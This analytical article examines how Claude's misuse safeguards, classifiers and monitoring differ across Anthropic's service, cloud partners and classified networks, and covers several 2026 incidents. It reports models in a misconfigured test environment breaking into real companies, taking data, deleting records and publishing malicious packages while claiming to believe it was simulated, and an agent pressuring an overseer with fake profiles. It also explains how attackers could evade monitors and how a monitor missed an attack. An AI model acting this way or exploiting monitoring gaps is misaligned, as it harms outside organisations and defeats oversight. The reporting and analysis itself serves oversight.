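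Updates are harder to keep uniform across platforms. When someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic has a model write many variations of the attack and trains the classifiers to block them, aiming to finish within days or weeks. Its engineers can install the new classifier on its own service as soon as it is ready, but for Bedrock they have to deliver it to AWS, which runs the software in every region. If AWS took an extra week to install it, an attacker who knew the jailbreak could move to Bedrock and keep using it for that week. Anthropic acknowledged in February that it had taken longer than it hoped to fix jailbreaks reported through its bug bounty and by outside testers, but it didn't give times for each platform.

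Access controls determine who may use Claude without the classifiers. Apart from government users, the largest exempt group in February was at a life sciences company that could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and the other exemptions covered a few hundred people in total. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who need them, instead of to the whole organisation. A host would therefore have to tell employees of such an organisation apart, which is difficult if they all use one program with one set of cloud credentials.

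Anthropic also reserved the right to switch the classifiers back on for an exempt customer that misused the model, but it would first have to find out about the misuse.

### Reading conversations afterwards

A monitor that reads stored conversations doesn't have to answer within a second, so the developer can use a slower, more capable model. The monitor can also look at many conversations together, which helps against attackers who divide a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had split their work into small technical tasks and told Claude they worked for a legitimate security company. Anthropic spent about ten days investigating and closed accounts as it identified them.

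The investigation would have been much harder if the hackers had spread their work over several platforms. Suppose a monitor flags any account that sends 30 suspicious requests in a month. An attacker who sends 60 from one account is flagged, but if he sends 20 each through Anthropic's own service, Bedrock and Vertex, he stays under the limit on all three. Three accounts on a single platform would also stay under the limit, but an investigator there could compare their wording, payment details and network addresses. That comparison is harder to make when three companies each hold a third of the records.

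By February 2026, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring for biological weapons misuse because, it wrote, the results had not been actionable enough to make it a priority. This weakens the complaint that customers on Bedrock escape such monitoring, since Anthropic was also using it less on its own service. The change also made Anthropic more reliant on its real-time classifiers. Later review is meant to find jailbreaks that get past those classifiers, so the loss is more serious than Anthropic's short explanation suggests.

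### Who keeps the conversations

On its own service, Anthropic decides what data to keep. Under the terms it published for business customers in 2025, it normally deleted prompts and answers within 30 days, but could keep those flagged as breaking its rules for up to two years. Some customers negotiated shorter periods or no storage.

On Bedrock and Vertex, the customer usually keeps the record of prompts and answers, if anyone does. Anthropic's setup guides for both platforms recommend that customers log this content for at least 30 days so that they can investigate misuse. According to the guides, turning on logging does not give the cloud company or Anthropic access to the content. A company can use the log to catch an employee who misuses the model, but a customer who is the attacker will leave logging off.

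According to its guidance on abuse, AWS runs its own automated classifiers to look for harmful content and recurring patterns, and may give model developers anonymised figures from them. Anthropic might therefore learn that attempts to get help with malware had doubled on Bedrock, but not who made them. Some developers require human review, which also takes place inside AWS.

Some monitoring carries over to a partner's platform, but a different company does it. Anthropic says it sent 15,079 reports of suspected child abuse material and related offences to the American clearing house for them between January and June 2026, and describes its detection tools as running on its "first-party services". According to AWS's guidance, Amazon Bedrock may scan for, block and report the same material. Anthropic's total doesn't show how much of this material people tried to process with Claude on Bedrock.

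Anthropic operates Claude itself on Microsoft's Foundry platform, so it can apply its own monitoring there. Customers who chose Foundry because they trusted Microsoft may find this less appealing.

| Where the model runs | Who may keep conversations | Who looks for misuse | Who can cut off a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Anthropic's own service | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude on Bedrock | The customer; AWS for certain models | AWS, mostly by automated tools | AWS |
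| Claude on Vertex | The customer, if it switches logging on | Google, under its cloud terms | Google |
| Claude in Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic or Microsoft |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft, normally for up to 30 days | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Claude Gov on classified clouds | The government | Not Anthropic | The government |

The table leaves out the classifiers, which Anthropic says run on all its commercial platforms.

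### How Microsoft watches OpenAI's models

Microsoft has run OpenAI's models on Azure for longer than any cloud has offered Claude, and it has described how it monitors their use. A filter checks prompts and answers in real time. A separate system looks for signs that a customer is repeatedly trying to produce prohibited content, for which Microsoft may store prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Automated tools review suspicious samples first. If the result is inconclusive, authorised Microsoft employees may read the text on locked-down computers, and a manager must approve their access each time. For customers in the European Economic Area, these employees are also located there.

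Microsoft promises its customers that OpenAI cannot see their prompts and answers, and AWS makes a similar promise about Anthropic. OpenAI therefore relies on Microsoft to notice misuse of OpenAI's models and act on it.

Customers with sensitive data, such as hospitals and law firms, can apply to have the storage and human review switched off. Microsoft approves them individually, and the real-time filter can stay on. This is sensible for a hospital, but it means Microsoft is least likely to find misuse in the accounts of the customers it trusts most, including misuse by an intruder with a stolen password.

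Microsoft has shown that a host can act against misuse. In December 2024 it sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to access its Azure OpenAI service and make images that broke its rules. It obtained a court order to seize a website the group used, and later named several of the people it believed responsible. A developer without Microsoft's lawyers and records of the stolen accounts could not easily have done the same.

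### Cutting off a customer

AWS reserves the right to ask a Bedrock customer how it uses the service, and may suspend customers who won't comply with its terms. Amazon also requires new Claude customers to describe their intended use before they start. Anthropic can complain to AWS about a customer, but it can't close an AWS account. If Anthropic wanted to cut off one Bedrock customer immediately and AWS disagreed, it would have to argue from its contract with AWS or threaten to withdraw the model from all Bedrock customers.

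A host also doesn't always know enough about a customer's activity to decide whether to intervene. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft investigated and in September disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that the unit used. The company said it had relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and had not looked at the customer's content. It thanked the *Guardian* for reporting information that Microsoft couldn't have obtained itself without breaking its privacy promises.

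The case partly supports both sides of the argument about oversight. Microsoft cut off part of a government customer's service, but only after journalists had found the evidence. A developer one step further from the customer would probably have known even less than Microsoft did.

### Claude on classified networks

In February 2026, Anthropic did not monitor use of Claude Gov or require blocking classifiers on it. It relied instead on the vetting that comes with a security clearance and on the security of the buildings and networks where people use the model. Anthropic was willing to serve as many authorised users as it had capacity for, and noted that millions of Americans hold Secret or Top Secret clearances.

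There is a reasonable case for letting a government use a model on its own networks without the company's classifiers or monitoring. Officials who study weapons threats need answers that the classifiers would block, and the government can monitor its networks itself without sending secret conversations to the company. A terrorist would also struggle to get a security clearance. But vetting does not exclude everyone dangerous. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

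Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less often, and in tests the model went along with misuse in some cases where Anthropic had not intended it to. It showed little or no change on measures of deception and sabotage. Because of infrastructure limits, Anthropic used a somewhat simpler test setup than usual, though it thought this made no important difference.

Anthropic was more worried about what its models might do inside governments than about individual officials misusing them. It discussed the possibility that a model could slant the information reaching decision-makers, to serve its own ends or those of someone who had secretly tampered with its training. It thought this unlikely with current models, but considered government use the source of most of this risk outside AI developers themselves. It admitted that it could monitor models far less at third parties than on its own systems,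 and that its limited view of government use made realistic testing harder. If someone had planted a hidden behaviour that appeared only in government work, it could not be confident of finding it before the model went into service.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

In the same month, the Defense Department and Anthropic fought publicly over who controlled Claude Gov. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March.

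The government argued in its court filings that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during a military operation if it thought the department had violated one of the company's limits. On this view, a supplier that claims a say in how the military uses its product is a danger even if it has never interfered.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who leads Anthropic's public sector work, said in a sworn declaration that the company had no remote off switch for the model and no hidden way into the systems running it. Anthropic staff could not log in to change or stop the model, he said, and could not see what military users typed. He said an update would need approval from both the government and its cloud provider.

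Ramasamy's description fits Anthropic's statement in February that it did not monitor the model, and the way AWS keeps developers out of Bedrock's accounts. But Anthropic also needed to say this to win, so outside technical evidence would be more convincing. If Ramasamy is right, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions. It could rely on the contract, on whatever Claude had learned to refuse, and on its freedom not to supply the next version. It would have had to learn from the department or the press whether the department was obeying the restrictions.

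The government's worry is hard to dismiss for models in general. A developer that could instantly cut off an official who was designing a weapon could also cut off an army in the middle of a battle, and few armies would accept that. Requiring the customer's approval for updates solves this problem, but it also keeps Anthropic from quickly repairing a dangerous flaw if the customer is slow or unwilling to approve the fix.

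On 26 March, federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that Anthropic was likely to show they were illegal retaliation. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled how much control a developer should keep over a model on a classified network.

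OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department as Anthropic's relationship with it collapsed. OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run and update its own classifiers, and keep OpenAI staff with security clearances involved. It expected to be able to verify for itself that the department respected its limits. If this works as described, OpenAI has kept the kind of oversight that Anthropic told the court it lacked. However, the public has only OpenAI's description of the arrangement, and a future government could object to OpenAI's control for the same reasons given against Anthropic.

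### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic knew that it was running Claude Gov without classifiers, but not that they were also off for the contractors who rate and test Claude's answers. According to The Next Web's coverage of the August 2026 risk report, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges with the models.

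The cause was a flag, a label attached to each request, that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It stopped the system from blocking anything. It also switched off logging, so the requests never reached any of the company's review systems. Those systems therefore couldn't show that blocking was off, and investigators later had to go back to the raw transcripts.

The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than just rate a fixed set of answers. Many of the vendors that vetted them had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that, before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave).

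These contractors outnumbered the commercial users with approved exemptions by nearly five to one. Nobody had decided to give the contractors unfiltered access. Outside evaluators also often work with reduced safeguards, but Anthropic selects them for that access, and in August it asked those testing unreleased models without full cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

To find out whether anyone had abused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search all user inputs from the affected period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly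 concerning misuse.

The search is fairly good evidence that large numbers of contractors weren't seeking help with weapons, but weaker evidence that no single careful attacker was. By Anthropic's account, a red-teaming job would have given an attacker access, and dangerous questions are part of that work. Staff also read few of the red-teaming transcripts. If the random sample came from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts outside Anthropic's own teams, and five of those belonged to an attacker, there was about a 66% chance that the sample missed all five. A reader who did open one of the five might still have taken it for an ordinary exercise.

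Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This fits its view that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a biological weapon. But an attacker could have spread the questions over many short conversations. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges with the models, far more than the dozens Anthropic thinks a novice would need.

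The gap is also hard to reconcile with the February report, which Anthropic wrote while the gap was still open. In a footnote, Anthropic said that if its classifiers were down and the model answered harmful questions, it would consider this similar to a period in which universal jailbreaks were available, though worse. It expected such periods to be rare, and had estimated that an effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The human-feedback platforms had been without classifiers for months. Although 50,000 contractors could use this gap, the comparison is a little unfair because anyone can use a public jailbreak.

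In February, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as "very low", but it now says the rating should have been "low". The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's August rating for biological risk was also low but not negligible, and considers that reasonable for now.

Anthropic was more troubled by what the gap suggested about the rest of its systems, and wrote that it now thought it was more likely to have other problems like this that it didn't know about. thezvi agreed that this was the right thing to worry about, and was struck by how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had bypassed them without a jailbreak. Sending one prohibited question a week from an ordinary contractor's account probably would have exposed the gap, but Anthropic's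 comparison of Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service would not have, because it left out the human-feedback platforms.

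## What failures in partner environments have shown

Anthropic's own mistake left its human-feedback platforms without classifiers. In 2026 it also dealt with failures in its partners' systems. In April, outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests in an outside evaluator's environment. Both partners were access partners, and no host was reported to have stolen weights in either case.

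### The group that reached Mythos Preview

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people from a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it, two weeks earlier. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous person familiar with the matter.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) summarised the rest of Bloomberg's account. One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's credentials, and used information from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI systems, to work out where to find Mythos Preview. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could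 use other unreleased Anthropic models.

According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its vendors' environments, and that it had found no breach outside that environment and no harm to its own systems. In its statement, Anthropic did not name the vendor, explain how anyone had got in or address the claim about other models. It does not appear to have published a full account of its findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the group had access to one model for two weeks or to several for longer.

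If Bloomberg's account is right, a contractor's login for one purpose also gave access to a model the contractor was not supposed to use. Role-based access should prevent this, because someone who guesses a model's address should still need permission to use it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* called the case a failure of vendor security as much as of model governance. That seems fair to the vendor only if it controlled which models its staff could reach. If Anthropic's servers accepted the contractor's credentials for Mythos Preview, much of the fault was Anthropic's.

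In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software security company Contrast Security, said a leak was almost bound to happen. He estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies had access. He also said that China must have breached the model already, but gave no evidence. His argument about numbers is sensible, but the reported leak came from a contractor rather than an approved company, and a count of Project Glasswing's members would have left that contractor out.

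The group reportedly avoided offensive hacking tasks to avoid being noticed. Monitoring for cyberattacks would find little in such conversations. To catch the group, Anthropic or the vendor would have had to monitor the account itself, for instance for one contractor's login appearing in several places at once.

No report claims that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could end the group's access once it knew which credentials to cancel.

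### Claude's attacks from a test environment

Irregular (called Pattern Labs when it worked with Anthropic on confidential computing) builds environments for testing how well models can attack computer systems. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that the exercise was a simulation without internet access. But the machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude ran without the usual classifiers, and in several runs it attacked real organisations.

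Anthropic described three incidents in July. In September, it published a longer assessment and added a fourth, which had happened in January. All four took place in evaluations that the same partner had built.

| Model | Runs | What it did | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Not described in detail |
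| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took user data and deleted records | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | No; it maintained that everything was simulated |
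| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, when it concluded that the target was real |

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew much of this assessment in September, admitting that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

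Anthropic's researchers had by then rerun the models from various points in the transcripts with changed evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, becoming much less likely to attack when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised an attack.

In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was unsure how well these results would apply to real systems. It also found that the internal model may have stopped by luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

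These findings make the security of the partner's environment more important, because a developer can't count on the model to stay within the exercise. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is probably true, but some tests need internet access, so isolation can't be the only safeguard.

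In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during the institute's own tests. The institute had given the model internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration. In the worst case, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. This description comes from a letter to Anthropic that 22 members of Congress signed and the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) released.

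### Months without an alarm

The earliest known incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Irregular had not noticed any of the four incidents, and neither had the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person who received an alert would usually have had time to stop it.

Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations the same day and identified three incidents the next day. It already had the evidence in its files, but it admitted in its August post that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished.

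Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. The four incidents involved seven runs. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 10% of its transcripts, it would have had about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of including at least one of the seven, and with a 1% sample, about a 7% chance. Anthropic did not give the size of its sample, and a reviewer who read one of the seven might still have thought the attack was part of the exercise, as Claude claimed to think.

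The July search of 141,006 runs missed a set of transcripts from tests that had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records for METR, which it had asked to investigate. The transcripts revealed a break-in before METR had begun its work. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

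Anthropic could do all this because it had the transcripts, but it could not run the same search on Bedrock. If a model there attacked someone over several months, Anthropic would have to wait for Amazon, the customer or the victim to notice.

The incidents are weak evidence about how well Amazon or Google guards the weights. Irregular was running experiments in which models were supposed to attack targets, and its mistake let a model reach the internet. Stealing the weights would require access to the file that holds them, and Anthropic reports that the evaluations ran on machines with no access to its sensitive systems. The incidents are better evidence about Anthropic's supervision of its partners, because Anthropic accepted that an environment was sealed when a fairly simple test would have shown that it wasn't.

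### One evaluator and three developers

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic's, had reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The OpenAI case is separate from the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape.

An Irregular spokesperson said that Meta's incident came from the same fault in the evaluation environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. The company told Semafor that the incident was not "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open. Irregular was still investigating when Anthropic published its findings, it told Axios (*Anthropic's models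 compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

At least two of the three developers were affected by the same fault at the same company, so these disclosures are not separate evidence that evaluators in general are careless. The shared cause is itself a concern. A developer that hires an outside tester gets a second opinion on its model, but if its competitors hire the same tester, one wrong setting can affect the safety tests of several leading models at once. The error can also distort the results, because testers can't measure how well a model does the task they set while it spends hours attacking the wrong company.

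A firm like Irregular is also an attractive target because it presumably holds credentials for unreleased models from several developers, often with reduced safeguards. Anyone who stole those credentials could use all the models until someone revoked access.

Sharing a partner has advantages too. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July, which gave the firm a chance to check its work for other clients, and any fix Irregular makes protects all of them. Developers could also pay for a joint inspection of Irregular, as European banks do with their cloud providers. This would be much easier to arrange than a joint audit of Amazon.

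Irregular was valued at about $450 million when it raised money in September 2025, and its clients include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Any of them could probably have insisted on inspecting its environments, but Anthropic can't expect to do the same with Amazon.

### What Anthropic now asks of evaluators

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. On 31 August it published a set of practices and announced that the evaluations had resumed under them. It had asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. The practices apply in full to cyber evaluations that partners run with their own software or test environments, and Anthropic also follows them internally. Customers who use models with the normal safeguards are exempt.

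The evaluator runs each test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and connects only to the model's API, the interface programs use to exchange messages with the model. The evaluator has to verify this configuration before every evaluation. This check would very likely have exposed the fault at Irregular, because the machines could reach the open internet without any workaround.

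The evaluator also keeps the API keys outside the sandbox. An API key is a secret that lets a program use the model. If a key were inside, an intruder or a model searching for a way to complete its task might find it and use the unguarded model for something else.

Before a series of runs, the evaluator asks the model to help find weaknesses in the sandbox. The model first studies the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the test, which runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic wants evaluators to test at length, because a weakness that a model finds once in a thousand attempts will probably turn up in an evaluation with several thousand runs.

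The evaluator must also confirm that the exercise has a solution. This matters because Opus 4.7 and the internal research model both turned to real systems after they had trouble reaching their intended targets. The early Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems when it could not abandon its task. The practices don't appear to require a way for the model to give up, though one seems easy to add.

Every prompt must state which targets and actions are in scope and where the network boundary lies. Anthropic wants evaluators to phrase the boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim that the model has no access. If the claim is false, the model can conclude that whatever it reaches is part of the simulation. The instruction still applies when the sandbox is faulty. Anthropic's reruns suggest that clearer limits would have helped a lot with Opus 4.7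 and less with Mythos 5.

Finally, a monitor has to watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time during each run. It is given the scope of the exercise, and it ends the run and alerts a person if the model leaves that scope. The evaluator can use either a second AI model or a set of fixed rules as the monitor.

The choice of monitor matters more than the practices suggest. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the old transcripts, the new live monitors reliably caught the attacks. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 attack, because Mythos 5's arguments led it to classify the environment as simulated. A fixed rule that ends the run whenever a machine contacts an unapproved address doesn't depend on the model's arguments, so evaluators would benefit from having one even if they also use a model as a monitor.

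The new rules make tests less realistic, because a sealed sandbox keeps the model off the internet and the test may underestimate what it could do there. If an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator will first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. That exception is sensible, but tests like the British institute's would depend heavily on that monitoring.

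### Who enforces the practices

As far as its public documents show, Anthropic sets the security requirements for evaluators. In August it called them "best practices" that it had asked evaluators to commit to, and most of them used the word "should". In September it described requirements that partners "must meet" before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic can enforce this firmer wording by refusing access. It has much more power over evaluators than over a host, because an evaluator that uses the model through an API has no copy to keep.

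It is less clear how Anthropic would learn that an evaluator had broken the rules. The evaluator verifies its own sandbox and runs its own monitor. The August post does not describe any inspection by Anthropic or an outside body, although in July the company promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors. The practices also set no deadline for telling Anthropic about an escape. A contract could require inspections and set a reporting deadline. Anthropic can also look for some signs of trouble itself by reading the evaluator's requests to the model, which presumably pass through Anthropic's servers.

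One reasonable objection to letting Anthropic do all the enforcing is that evaluators are supposed to judge its models independently. A developer that can cut off a tester for breaking a security rule could misuse that power against a tester whose results it disliked. An independent inspector, perhaps paid for by several developers together, could check sandboxes without a stake in the test results.

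The practices do not yet cover the larger group of partners that use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. In August Anthropic was still developing companion practices for them and promised to share more soon. Those will be harder to write because the companies in Project Glasswing use the model to look for flaws in real products, some of them while running, whereas an evaluator can usually test a model against invented targets in an isolated environment. A ban on internet access would often be impractical for these companies. Clear scope and live monitoring would probably be easier to apply.

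In their August letter, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether it had verified the integrity of Irregular's environment, why Irregular had not detected the incidents, and whether Anthropic had helped to design or review Irregular's monitoring. Casar (2026), the Texas congressman who led the effort, wrote again on 2 September to complain that Anthropic's reply was insufficient and that it had not released the logs. He asked whether anyone at either company had noticed unusual traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, had been responsible for reading the network logs. If nobody was, then other hosts that promise to keep audit logs should also be asked who is responsible for reading them.

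METR may be able to answer some of this. Under the agreement Anthropic described in September, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

METR has since published two other reviews of Anthropic's work, neither of which is the incident review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact it but made no redactions. METR's report of 5 November covers how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* described it as separate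 from the investigation of the break-ins. METR does not appear to have published findings from that investigation by that date, so the public account of what went wrong between Anthropic and Irregular still comes mostly from Anthropic.
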